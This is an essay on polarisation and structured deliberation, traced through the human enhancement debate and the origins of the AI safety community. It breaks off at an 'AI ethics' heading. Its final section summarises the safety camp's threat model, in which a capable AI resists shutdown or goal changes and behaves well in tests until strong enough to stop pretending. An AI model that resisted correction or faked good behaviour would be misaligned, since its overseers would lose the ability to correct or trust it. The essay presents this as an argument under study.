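# How camps form in debates about AI risk, and whether structured deliberation changes them

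## How technology disputes harden, and what structured deliberation is

Three communities dominate the debate about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The AI safety community consists of researchers and advocates who worry mainly about losing control of very capable AI. Many of them think this could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. The AI ethics community worries mainly about present harms, such as biased decisions, surveillance and concentrated power. Accelerationists think developers should build AI as fast as possible, with little or no regulation aimed at catastrophic risk. Each community has become a camp, meaning that its members share a position, a vocabulary and trusted sources, and mostly cite and work with one another. A dispute is entrenched when people no longer switch camps in response to new evidence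 and arguments.

Older disputes over technology, including those over genetically modified crops, nuclear power and medicine that raises abilities above the healthy norm, also produced camps. Governments and researchers have tried to soften some of these divisions with structured deliberation, in which organisers choose the participants, supply evidence from more than one side and set rules for the discussion. Researchers disagree about what hardens such disputes, and whether deliberation can help depends on the cause.

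### What polarisation means

The word "polarisation" has too many meanings. *Knowledge through social networks* cites a review that lists nine. In disputes over technology, the most important ones to distinguish are distance between positions, dislike of the other side, and sorting by party.

The simplest of these is distance between opinions. In the extreme case, opinions cluster at two opposite ends, with few people in between. *Do Polarization Narratives Apply to Politics on the Periphery?* describes this pattern as highly unlikely in practice. People divide over particular issues, but only a minority are consistently at the same end across issues, and political elites are further apart than the public.

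Dislike, which political scientists call affective polarisation, can grow without such distance. Druckman, Green and Iyengar (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?*, describe American partisans who increasingly dislike and distrust people affiliated with the other party.

Sorting can divide parties without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose half the voters in each of two parties want strict rules on some technology. If voters then switch parties until everyone who wants strict rules belongs to one party and everyone who opposes them belongs to the other, the parties become wholly opposed on that issue. Mason (2015) argues in *I Disrespectfully Agree* that this kind of alignment between party and outlook increases bias, activism and anger in the United States without an equal shift in positions on issues. A discussion might therefore reduce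 hostility without bringing participants' views closer, or the reverse, so an evaluator has to ask about both hostility and views.

### Selective trust

One explanation of entrenchment is that people weigh evidence by who supplied it. Suppose a believer puts the probability of some serious risk at 60% and a sceptic puts it at 5%. Researchers then publish a finding that is four times as likely if the risk is real as if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, each person multiplies their odds by four. The believer's odds go from 1.5 to 1 up to 6 to 1, or about 86%. The sceptic's go from 1 to 19 up to 4 to 19, or about 17%. The gap in percentage points grows at first, but after three such findings it has shrunk, with the sceptic at 77% and the believer at 99%.

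The sceptic may also distrust the researchers. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) points out that even rational people respond less than the evidence seems to warrant if they suspect hidden motives. Its updating rule averages the source's account of how it produces findings with an alternative account, weighted by trust. Suppose the alarming result turns up 80% of the time if the risk is real and 20% of the time if it is not, which gives the likelihood ratio of four. The sceptic thinks it equally likely that the researchers are honest and that they would have announced an alarm whatever they found. The chance of hearing an alarm is then 90% if the risk is real and 60% if it is not. The ratio drops to 1.5, and the sceptic ends up putting the probability of the risk at about 7%.

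This sceptic can be persuaded, but slowly. If the sceptic suspects each team separately, eight such findings from eight different teams would raise the sceptic's estimate above 50%, while a sceptic who trusts the teams would need only three. If the sceptic instead suspects the whole camp at once, the estimate never rises above 8%, because a dishonest camp would also produce a string of unanimous alarms. After the second alarm, each further one lowers the estimate back towards 5%.

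*Scientific Polarization* (Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall, 2017) simulates a scientific community of two to twenty agents, who choose between a familiar action that succeeds half the time and a new one that is better. Each agent starts with a random level of confidence in the new action. Those above 50% try it, record how often it works and share the results with everyone. Those below stick to the familiar action, from which nobody learns anything. All the agents want the same thing and report honestly. Their only flaw is that the further apart two agents' beliefs are, the less each trusts the other's data.

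Without that flaw, every run ended in consensus, usually on the truth. With it, across all settings, half the runs ended in a stable split, 40% in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the wrong answer. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against relying on those shares, since they depend on the settings, and they counted a run as split even if a single agent held out. The more useful finding is that a permanent split occurred only when agents completely ignored data from those whose beliefs were too far from their own. When trust shrank with distance but never quite vanished, everyone agreed in the end, though it took two or three times as long. In a harsher version, where agents took a distrusted colleague's result as a sign that the opposite was true, the doubters ended up almost certain of the falsehood.

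The gap can also be self-reinforcing. In one worked example, an agent with confidence 0.6 gets a good result and rises to 0.88, while a warier colleague at 0.3 sees the same data and rises only to 0.45. The gap between them has grown from 0.3 to 0.43, so the colleague will discount the next result even more heavily.

O'Connor and Weatherall's real-world example is chronic Lyme disease. Most physicians doubt that the infection persists after a short course of antibiotics, but a minority, backed by thousands of patients, treat it with long courses. Both groups want to relieve suffering and can read the same trials, but each discounts the other's evidence. The majority see the minority as quacks, and the minority see the majority as paid by industry. A simulation can show how distrust could cause this split, but not that it did. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), a related paper by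 the same pair, calls its own result a "how-possibly" one, and the label applies here too. The model does show that such a split can arise without bad faith or stupidity. It also suggests, as a remedy, having a neutral group whose beliefs are closer to both sides review the evidence.

Trust may not be the whole problem. *Change My View?* (2026) describes a model by the philosopher Freeborn in which rational agents agree on how reliable the evidence is but still split, because their background beliefs lead them to interpret it differently. More evidence can then deepen the disagreement. If two camps are divided for this reason, a neutral review would do little, and they would have to argue about their background beliefs instead.

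### Groups, identities and organisations

Group polarisation requires discussion, whereas selective trust can operate between people who never meet. Sunstein (2009), in *Going to Extremes*, defines group polarisation as the tendency of a deliberating group to end up at a more extreme position in the direction its members already leaned, and reports that researchers have found it in hundreds of studies. *Deliberative Trouble* gives two mechanisms. Members of a like-minded group know mostly arguments for their own side, so discussion gives each of them new reasons to go further. They also compare themselves with one another, and those who want the group's good opinion shift their positions to keep it. The effect is stronger when members share a salient identity and meet regularly without hearing the other side, as people in a camp tend to do.

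Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that disputes harden because of the personal consequences of holding a belief. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, tested their scientific knowledge and their skill with numbers, and scored their values. People with hierarchical and individualist values gave an average rating of 3.15, and people with egalitarian and communitarian values gave 7.4. This gap was wider among people with higher test scores, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance caused it. Concern rose slightly with test scores among the egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell among the hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap over nuclear power also widened with test scores.

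Kahan and colleagues attribute the pattern to identity-protective reasoning, which makes it look almost sensible. One person's opinion about the climate has no effect on the climate, but the wrong opinion can lose that person friends and standing at work. People therefore benefit from agreeing with their group, and those who reason well are better at finding grounds for doing so. The survey supports this explanation only in part. The correlations are weak, a single survey cannot show that learning science drives people apart, and Kahan and colleagues themselves call for experiments. Some respondents may also have answered to show loyalty to their group. *Do you really believe that?* cites research in which people declare values to raise their standing in a group while privately holding other views. Where that happens, the camps are closer together than their stated views suggest.

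Some organisations also benefit when a dispute continues. In 1954 the heads of the large American tobacco firms set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, supposedly to investigate the health effects of smoking. As O'Connor and Weatherall recount, it was a propaganda body that passed on selected, misleading results, and outsiders had little way to tell it from a real research institute. Elected politicians can benefit from a dispute without deceiving anyone. According to *Did COVID-19 change the political communication of polarizing leaders?*, politicians in the United States and then in Europe discovered that taking extreme positions polarised voters and won their votes. Advocacy groups that recruit staff and donors to fight for one side plausibly have a milder version of the same incentive.

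It is hard to give general advice about trust, because distrust is the right response to a tobacco committee. O'Connor and Weatherall discuss a model by Holman and Bruner in which a biased agent feeds a community slanted results, and the community does better when its members can learn to discount that agent. Discounting honest opponents in the same way produces the permanent splits described above. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest judging a source by whether its data persistently differ from most other sources' data, instead of by whether its beliefs differ from one's own. They concede that this is harder.

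### Four formats

Two of the formats ask members of the public to make recommendations. In a citizens' assembly, organisers pick the members by lot (sortition) and usually adjust the result to match the population. Ieva Česnulaitytė compares the formats in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The six assemblies in the OECD's database averaged 90 members and nearly 19 days of meetings, spread over 47 weeks. Members hear from experts, interest groups and people the decision would affect, and can ask for more witnesses. With trained facilitators, they then weigh the trade-offs and vote on recommendations, often adding a minority report. Under the OECD's *Deliberative Democracy Toolbox*, the public authority answers each recommendation with reasons. An assembly produces a report and a set of votes,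 but does not by itself measure how far members changed their views.

The consensus conference is smaller. The Danish Board of Technology developed it in 1987, and it has often been used to discuss new technology since. *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026) describes a panel of 12 to 16 citizens who study the subject over two weekends and then question stakeholders and policymakers at a public conference. According to Involve's *Consensus Conference*, the panel sets the questions and chooses the witnesses. This limits what a sponsor can leave out. The conference produces a document recording what the panel agreed on. At a 1999 conference on gene technology in food, fourteen citizens asked for a Gene Technology Office to oversee labelling and for a licence fee on companies selling modified foods. Sixteen people are too few to represent a national population, and the format does not require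 panelists to record their opinions beforehand.

A deliberative poll, devised in 1988 by James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, measures opinion before and after deliberation. Pollsters survey a random sample, invite its members to a weekend of balanced briefing papers, moderated small groups and questions to competing experts, and then repeat the survey questions. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* counts more than 150 such events in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, and reports "dramatic, statistically significant changes in views" every time. The changes can run in opposite directions. In Sofia in 2007, support for housing the Roma minority in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%, while agreement that Roma neighbourhoods breed crime and disease rose from 60% to 69%. Participants write no joint recommendations, and Česnulaitytė notes that they have no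 room to influence the process.

All three formats mostly recruit people from outside the dispute, whereas adversarial collaboration recruits the people who disagree. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted it as a replacement for the usual round of critique, reply and rejoinder. The opposing researchers, often working with a neutral arbiter, settle in advance what evidence would decide between them, jointly gather it, and publish the result whichever side it favours. Forecasters have adapted the idea to the debate about AI catastrophe by searching for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the larger dispute.

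Kahneman expected adversarial collaboration to change few minds. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, he recalls designing experiments with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, to settle a disagreement between them. Whoever lost would find, within minutes, a clever reason why the result fitted their theory after all. He later spent six or seven years on a joint paper with Gary Klein, an admirer of expert intuition, and both had to overcome their own "tribes'" objections to the collaboration. They agreed on when to trust intuition and became warm friends, but kept their opposing tastes. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% gave an answer too complicated to class either way. Nobody said the results favoured the opponent.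 The survey relied on participants' memories, nearly all of them had finished their projects, and it did not measure beliefs before and after.

### Two tests

To test whether deliberation changes people's positions, researchers need to survey participants before and after it, and survey a similar group that stays at home at the same two times. Without that comparison, a change in participants' positions is weak evidence, because the news may have shifted everybody's views that month, and people who give up a weekend to discuss a subject may be unusually open to persuasion. Members of the public with no settled view of a technology may also learn a great deal in a weekend, but that is no reason to expect the same of committed campaigners.

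It is easier to show that deliberation changed policy than that it improved policy, because the camps disagree about what a better policy would be. Even change can be hard to attribute, since a government that accepts a recommendation may have already planned to do the same thing, so its earlier plans count as evidence. The fairest signs of improvement are ones that neither camp controls: whether the decision rested on accurate facts, whether it survived a change of government, and whether the harms that opponents predicted occurred. A meeting may also change its members' minds without changing the law, and a government may adopt a report whose writers held the same views before they met.

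## The human enhancement debate, 1985 to 2026

Human enhancement means using medicine or technology to raise people's abilities above the healthy norm. Philosophers, doctors and politicians have argued about it for forty years, mostly about techniques that nobody could yet use. Bioconservatives oppose enhancement, usually to protect human nature or dignity. Bioliberals think governments should generally permit it, and transhumanists promote it. The leading figures on each side read and answered one another, so the dispute is a fair test of what published argument alone can do.

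### Two camps and a presidential council

The dispute depends on a distinction between treating people and improving them. *Enhancing 'Human Nature'* (Fisher, 2021) traces it to a 1985 paper by the gene-therapy researcher William French Anderson. A therapy returns a patient to normal functioning, while an enhancement takes someone beyond it. Anderson's example of an enhancement was putting an extra growth-hormone gene into a healthy child. Bioethicists were using the distinction routinely by the mid-1990s, although some cases are hard to classify. Vaccines, for example, give healthy people a resistance that people normally lack, yet hardly anyone objects to them as enhancements.

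In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, and some of its members later helped start the AI safety community. *Bioethics and Transhumanism* (Porter, 2017) describes the movement's aim as changing the human organism radically enough to overcome fundamental human limits. Bostrom has suggested that the resulting "posthumans" might exceed us in intelligence by about as much as we exceed a beetle.

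In the United States the opponents had an official platform. President George W. Bush set up the President's Council on Bioethics in 2001 and made Leon Kass, a physician and ethicist, its chair. Its members included the philosopher Michael Sandel and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. The council took up cloning first. In 2002, after months of discussion, the members unanimously opposed cloning to produce children but were still divided over cloning embryos for research, with ten in favour of a four-year moratorium and seven in favour of allowing it under regulation.

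*Beyond Therapy*, the Council's October 2003 report on enhancement, covered four things people hope to get from biotechnology: better children, superior performance, ageless bodies and happy souls. The members worried mainly that reaching these goals by biological means might spoil what made those goals worth having, as when an athlete wins on steroids. They proposed no legislation.

Four months later the White House dropped two members of the minority of seven, the biologist Elizabeth Blackburn and the ethicist William May, and appointed three new Council members. Blackburn publicly blamed her dismissal on her disagreement with the administration over embryo research, and Kass denied that politics had played any part. Whoever was right, people who already distrusted the Council now had a reason to discount its reports. The Obama administration closed it in June 2009, saying it wanted a body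 that would offer practical policy options, and set up a replacement that November.

### The case against enhancement

In a 1997 essay on cloning, Kass argued from repugnance. Some acts, he wrote, such as incest between consenting adults or eating the dead, horrify us even though we struggle to explain exactly what is wrong with them. He conceded that revulsion is not itself an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But he argued that our failure to explain the horror does not show that it is mistaken, and that cloning belongs among these acts. He later wrote of enhancement that "initial repugnances are hard to translate into sound moral arguments".

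That concession is the argument's weak point, because we then need a way to tell wise revulsion from unwise revulsion. Roache and Savulescu (2016), in *Enhancing Conservatism*, give the example of Raymond Vande Wiele, a doctor who objected so strongly to in vitro fertilisation (IVF) that he sabotaged a colleague's attempt at it, but who was co-director of an IVF clinic a decade later.

Sandel objects to the attitude behind enhancement, which he called "a Promethean aspiration to remake nature". He thinks parents who design a child lose the ability to accept a child as a gift. He also sees a harm beyond the family, because people who see their talents as luck have more reason to share the rewards with the less lucky than people who think they or their parents chose those talents. Healing a sick child is different, in his view, because it restores natural abilities without trying to master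 them. Sandel accepts that enhancement is comparable to the ways parents already shape their children, such as schools, diets and violin lessons, and he concludes that a good deal of intensive parenting is objectionable too.

In *Towards Human Bioprogress*, the law professor Toomey attacks the premise instead, arguing that refusing to accept what nature gives us is the best thing about our species because it led to fire, cities and medicine.

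Fukuyama's concern is political equality. He argued in 2002 that people have equal rights because they share some essential human quality, which he called Factor X, that remains when we ignore everything accidental about them. Re-engineering human nature might damage this quality, and enhanced people might then claim more rights than the rest of us. Fukuyama admits that he cannot say simply what Factor X is. Critics can also point out that people already differ enormously in intelligence, strength and health, yet most of us do not think the clever deserve more rights.

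### The case for enhancement

Bostrom and Toby Ord published the reversal test in 2006. Suppose a safe treatment would raise a country's average IQ from 100 to 110, and a critic thinks this would make the country worse off. Bostrom and Ord would ask the critic about lowering the average to 90, which nearly everyone thinks would also make the country worse off. A critic who agrees must believe that the present average is the best one, or close to it. This could be true, but it would be a remarkable coincidence, because human intelligence evolved under ancient conditions and without regard to anybody's wellbeing. Unless the critic can explain why the present average is best, we should suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are.

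Some explanations would be good enough. Much taller people would strain their hearts, which evolved for smaller bodies, and would have to rebuild their doorways. A treatment might also carry unknown risks. To answer critics who object to the disruption of change, Bostrom and Ord added a second step. They imagined a poison entering the water supply that will slightly damage everyone's brain, and a permanent gene therapy that would exactly offset the damage. Most people would take the therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and everyone is about to become cleverer than before the accident. If it would be absurd to put the poison back, then higher intelligence cannot be so bad, and the original objection looks like bias.

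The test works against people who predict bad consequences, but it is much weaker against Sandel, who can say without contradiction that parents should not engineer their children's intelligence in either direction.

Julian Savulescu, the most cited bioliberal, argues that parents have a duty to enhance their children. His 2001 principle of procreative beneficence states that parents who can choose among possible children should choose the one they expect to have the best life. Most people would agree that a couple with two otherwise identical IVF embryos should avoid the one predisposed to asthma. On Savulescu's view, asthma matters because it makes a life go worse. If a poor memory or a miserable temperament does too, parents have the same kind of reason to avoid those, and the distinction between therapy and enhancement does not matter morally in itself.

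In a 2005 paper, Savulescu imagined a brilliant child who needs a cheap dietary supplement to stay brilliant. He argued that parents who neglected to provide it would be doing wrong, then asked why it would be any better to withhold the supplement from an ordinary child whom it would make brilliant.

The two arguments cover different cases. A couple who choose one embryo over another do not benefit any child, because the child they passed over never exists. Only a treatment such as the supplement, or an edit to a particular embryo, makes someone better off than they would have been. Rob Sparrow, another critic, pointed out that women live longer than men, so parents who followed Savulescu's principle strictly would have only daughters. Roache and Savulescu answer that parents and societies must balance welfare against other values. That is sensible, but bioconservatives can then ask why giftedness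 should not be one of those values.

### Why the argument stalled

In 2009 the philosophers Rebecca Roache and Steve Clarke concluded that the debate had reached an impasse. They mainly blamed the bioconservatives, who held that we should honour our intuitions about the special value of being human even if nobody can find reasons for them. Without reasons, an opponent who does not share an intuition has no way to assess it. Roache and Clarke agreed that intuition is often a good guide, but thought cognitive biases had distorted many intuitions about enhancement. They warned that bioconservatives who refused to examine their intuitions would lose influence over policy.

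This is fair to Kass, but bioliberals also have a restrictive rule. According to Roache and Savulescu, a bioliberal thinks a good reason for banning a technology must refer to harm or unfairness. That excludes the objections Kass and Sandel consider most important, which they would keep even if enhancement were safe and available to everyone. Each side's rule about what counts as a reason therefore gives little weight to the other side's central argument. Toomey, who favours enhancement, calls such debates "a dialogue of the deaf" and criticises his own side for answering worries about the meaning of life with statistics. As in Freeborn's model, background beliefs divided the two sides, so a neutral review of the science would not have helped much.

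Distrust probably made things worse. Kass complained in 1997 that the public had "been softened up" to the idea of cloning since the 1960s. Clarke and Roache argued in 2012 that liberal governments could use the fact that intuitions change by introducing enhancements in whatever way would win the most acceptance from conservatives. A bioconservative who read that would have had good reason to be suspicious.

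### Attempts to bridge the gap

Roache and Savulescu tried arguing from shared values. They asked readers to imagine an enhancement that increases everything bioconservatives prize, such as wisdom, humility and the ability to see children as gifts. A bioconservative who still objects must have a reason other than the loss of those qualities, perhaps that the procedure leads people to treat others as less than fully human, or that a person can have too much humility. Bioliberals also care about dehumanisation, so the two sides would at least be discussing the same thing. Roache and Savulescu also suggested that bioconservatives could borrow John Stuart Mill's defence of originality, which liberals already admire.

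Roache and Savulescu's restatement of the conservative case separates objections that people often treat as one. But both come from the permissive side, and they restated the case in terms they could accept, leaving out the part that the two sides never shared. Sandel could answer that people who engineer humility into themselves have missed the point of humility. Roache and Savulescu also did not test whether their restatement changed any bioconservative's mind.

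In 2005 Erik Parens, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center in New York State, proposed instead that most people feel both gratitude for what we have received and a creative urge to improve it. Critics of enhancement speak mainly from gratitude and enthusiasts from the urge to improve, but each can recognise the other's attitude in themselves. Parens also denied that the two sides correspond to political conservatives and liberals.

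There is good evidence that people's views on enhancement are more mixed than the camps suggest. Sandel, a critic of enhancement, defended embryo research. Roache and Savulescu agree that consumer culture promotes dubious values, and think it wise to question what enhancement offers. Perhaps the best example is a member of a British citizens' jury, described below. At 16, newly diagnosed with a genetic condition and furious about it, this juror would have wanted it taken away. At nearly 50, after a happy life that the condition had helped to shape, the juror would not remove it, but said the answer might change a week before the next operation.

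Ambivalence makes for better conversation, but a government still has to either allow embryo selection for intelligence or forbid it. Parens's idea also doesn't describe everyone. Toomey urges his side to take the conservative view of life seriously, but then calls that view "so obviously wrong". In *Challenges in the Human Enhancement Debate*, Kudlek suggests a more practical way to get past the exchange of pros and cons, by first asking whether a particular enhancement is coherent, feasible and effective.

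### Contact with the laboratory

Kudlek's first question matters because many critics think that both sides have lost touch with what science can do. *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics* (Rueda, 2023) collects their complaints, including that writers begin with "if this became possible" and end by treating it as an urgent problem. Savulescu and Ingmar Persson, for example, imagined a "God Machine" that monitors everyone's thoughts and intervenes just before anyone does something terrible. Rueda defends such stories as a way of testing moral principles, but accepts that they are of little use for writing regulations.

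In *Discussions on Human Enhancement Meet Science*, Żuradzki, Bystranowski and Dranseika (2025) started with 19,488 texts published since 1971 in seven leading bioethics journals. They used a topic model, software that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to pick out the 1,360 papers most typical of five enhancement-related topics. They then traced 10,946 references from those papers.

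About half of the references (49.6%) were to articles in natural science and engineering journals, but many of those articles were commentaries on ethics, including the three that the enhancement papers cited most. Żuradzki and colleagues read a random sample of 100 of the cited science-journal articles and found that 41 reported no empirical research. Of the other 59, the enhancement papers used only 20 as evidence for a specific finding in biology or medicine. The most cited experiment, the first use of the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos in 2015, had 18 citations, while Savulescu's paper on procreative beneficence had 80. Żuradzki and colleagues concluded that "science-fictional habits of mind" affect much of the debate.

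I think the numbers support a milder conclusion. When the data ended, Savulescu's paper had been out for about twenty years and the CRISPR experiment for about six, so they had averaged roughly four and three citations a year, respectively. In the enhancement papers, 25.5% of references were to biomedical research journals, compared with 7.6% in bioethics as a whole. The five topics included some that were only distantly related to enhancement, such as reviving extinct animals. Experiments also cannot determine whether parents have a duty to improve their children. Żuradzki and colleagues did not sort the papers by camp, so we cannot tell whether one side was more detached from science than the other.

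### What ended the standoff

The two sides did not resolve their disagreement. I know of no leading figure who changed camps, although nobody has surveyed the participants systematically.

Public interest did fade. Levin (2018), in *What Happened to Bioethics?*, writes that American politicians had not fought prominently over bioethics since about 2010. Levin, who opposed embryo research, attributes this partly to luck. The fiercest fight had been over stem cells from human embryos, and scientists then learned to make adult cells behave like embryonic ones. By 2018 the US National Institutes of Health was spending about 50% more on these cells than on human embryonic stem cells. A new technique could not end the enhancement dispute in the same way, because the dispute is about whether parents should choose a child's traits. Academic interest, meanwhile, grew. In the journals that Żuradzki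 and colleagues studied, the share of text devoted to the enhancement topic rose from 0.03% in the late 1970s to 0.97% in 2016–2020.

The question under debate changed most. After researchers introduced CRISPR as a gene-editing tool in 2012, it became practical to change the DNA of an embryo, and so of its descendants. Expert committees used the old distinction between therapy and enhancement to set enhancement aside. In 2017 the US National Academies accepted that trials of heritable editing might be permissible "only [in] the most compelling circumstances", to prevent serious disease. They advised against trials for any purpose beyond treating or preventing disease and disability until there had been more public debate.

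A year later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. He had altered a gene called CCR5 to make them resistant to HIV. Their fathers had the virus but their mothers did not. The embryos were not ill, so the edit was arguably closer to an enhancement than to a cure, though most of the outrage was about safety and secrecy. A court sentenced He to three years in prison. Nicol, Niemeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy*, reviewed the expert reports that followed and found cautious support in them for allowing heritable editing in principle, at some future date and within strict limits. No country clearly allowed it at the time, apart from mitochondrial donation, which replaces a small set of faulty genes with a donor's. The World Health Organization's committee acknowledged that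 no clear line separates therapy from enhancement, but still called for stronger oversight of enhancement.

Both camps could accept this arrangement. Bioconservatives had a near-universal prohibition. The official reasons for it were mostly safety, consent and fair access, which bioliberals also consider valid, so nobody had to decide whether a safe and fairly shared enhancement would still be wrong.

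In 2025 the American companies Nucleus Genomics and Herasight began selling services that rank a couple's IVF embryos by their predicted traits, including intelligence. The companies add up the small effects of many genetic variants into a score, and the parents choose an embryo without any editing. The gains are probably modest, since a couple has few embryos and the scores capture only part of the differences between people, but this is the choice Savulescu described in 2001. Other start-ups, including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced in the same year that they would work towards editing embryos to prevent disease. Springer Nature Communities' *Do Human Enhancement Debates Follow Science?* notes that thousands of genes affect intelligence, along with a person's environment, which is a reason to doubt that editing for intelligence will follow soon.

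### Citizens' juries on genome editing

Citizens' juries, which are smaller and shorter than citizens' assemblies, gave members of the public a say on the new question. The first Australian jury on it met in Canberra in June 2021. Researchers at the universities of Tasmania and Canberra used stratified random sampling to recruit 23 people with a mix of demographics and opinions on gene editing, plus a control group of 21. Over four days the jurors heard from seven experts and discussed the conditions under which human genome editing "might be acceptable".

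That wording left enhancement possible, and the jurors rejected it. *Genome Editing* (barnoldlaw, 2021), a law blog post, reproduces the interim report with its twelve recommendations. The jurors wanted regulators to prohibit enhancement by heritable editing, and to prohibit non-clinical uses of non-heritable editing "for now". They supported more research on heritable editing for disease. These were majority views, and some jurors remained opposed to any use of embryos. In the Australian Department of Health's *Is human gene editing good for our health?*, one juror described worries about enhanced soldiers and an elite with designer babies.

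The organisers reported that jurors' positions had shifted considerably, mostly towards greater acceptance of the technology. The study had a control group, which makes its design better than most. But Participedia's *Australian Citizens' Jury on Genome Editing* (2022) records that participants said they had heard no strong critics of genome editing. We should expect opinion to become more favourable if most of the witnesses are favourable, so the shift is weak evidence of how a balanced hearing would affect jurors' views.

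All 21 members of the British jury, which met in September 2022, had personal experience of genetic disease. Seven had a condition themselves, nine were parents of someone with a condition, and five were other close relatives. The organisers drew them from 95 eligible volunteers, largely at random within set quotas. Wellcome Connecting Science's *Evaluation Report UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023) states that they were not a random sample of the population. They spent four days discussing whether there were "any circumstances" in which a UK government should consider changing the law to allow the editing of embryos for serious genetic conditions.

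At the end of the second day, 16 jurors voted yes, 2 voted no and 3 did not know. Some jurors then complained that the word "any" made it very hard to say no, and that the organisers had designed the question to get a positive answer. The facilitators replaced the choice with a scale from 0 to 10. On the third day 5 jurors chose 9 or 10, and on the fourth day 13 did. Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022) gives the final result as 17 to 4 in favour. Two of those four had placed themselves at 6, which meant uncertain but leaning towards yes. The other two thought that a change might be acceptable in future but not now.

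The jurors had become more enthusiastic, but nobody had polled them before the first day, and there was no control group. The witnesses included critics, among them a bioethicist who argued for waiting and a disability advocate who saw editing as a threat to disabled people's identity. A sceptic could still object that Wellcome Connecting Science, which commissioned and led the jury, shares a parent company with a major genome research institute.

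The jurors' deepest disagreement, which the camps had hardly discussed, tended to divide parents whose children had died of a genetic disease from people living with one. During an argument about which conditions count as "serious", one juror asked, "Does that seriousness reduce the value of my life?" The jury addressed this disagreement in several of its fifteen recommendations, for example by asking for genuine freedom to refuse editing and for balanced information about life with each condition.

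The British organisers asked only about serious conditions, told the jurors to assume that editing would be perfectly accurate, and placed editing within clinical services for genetics patients, so that the discussion would focus "on disease rather than enhancement". The jurors raised enhancement anyway. Several wondered how anyone could draw a line between the two, and in its report the jury opposed any use of editing for enhancement. Nobody had made the case for enhancement to them, so their opposition is better evidence of their initial views than of how they would respond to Savulescu or Bostrom.

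*A virtual deliberative public engagement study on heritable genome editing* (Thaldar, Townsend and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan for 25 to 30 South Africans to discuss 15 policy questions, including some on enhancement. Participants would first have to pass an exam on the subject, which would probably make the discussion better informed but the group less typical of the country.

The juries have had little visible effect on the law so far. The University of Canberra reports that Australia's gene technology regulator and its medical research council received the jurors' report well. The Australian parliament legalised mitochondrial donation, which most of the jurors had cautiously supported, but the bill was already before parliament when they met.

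## How the AI safety, AI ethics and accelerationist camps formed

In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, newly on leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI, said that a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, recounts this in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024).

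AI safety grew out of transhumanist circles that supported human enhancement, while AI ethics grew out of tests of software that companies and governments were already using. The accelerationist camp formed last, in 2022, and shares some of its origins with the safety camp, which it attacks.

### AI safety

In the 1990s, transhumanists argued about the future on a mailing list run by the extropians, an early transhumanist group. Participants included Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught teenager. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, originally to build superhuman AI as soon as possible. He then came to believe that such an AI would probably kill everyone unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals, and the institute switched to that problem. It is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, where NPR found a cluster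 of people working on the problem. Yudkowsky's essays also attracted the readers who built LessWrong, a forum whose members call themselves rationalists.

Bostrom defined existential risk in a 2002 paper, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and published *Superintelligence*, the AI safety camp's best-known book, in 2014.

Technology fortunes funded the AI safety camp. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity, to start research on existential risk from AI, according to *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024), in which bioethicists criticise the camp. More money came through effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Many of them became longtermists, who think that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces today's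 safety network to LessWrong and to the movement's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously. They also paid to train people who went on to work in AI companies, think tanks and the federal government.

The camp's argument, as Häggström sets it out, starts with evolution, which produced human intelligence by a crude search. That search is unlikely to have found the best possible design, so engineers should eventually be able to build machines far better than us at planning, persuasion and research. This may happen soon. A detailed forecast in 2020 gave a median date of about 2050, and by 2024 many people at the leading companies expected such machines within ten years.

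Such a machine would not automatically share our values. Under the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence, so a very intelligent machine's only goal might be to make paperclips. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, because those help achieve nearly any goal. The paperclip machine will make fewer paperclips if someone switches it off, cuts its supplies or rewrites its goal, so it has a reason to prevent all three. It also has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to stop pretending, which would make good behaviour in tests weak evidence of safety. In 2024 Häggström knew of no convincing plan for giving a superhuman machine the right goals.

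The argument doesn't depend on longtermism, though critics often attack it on those grounds. Häggström now avoids appealing to future generations, since the people at risk include everyone alive. The word "goal" is a better target, because someone can accept everything above about a machine that relentlessly pursues one aim and still doubt that companies will build one.

### AI ethics

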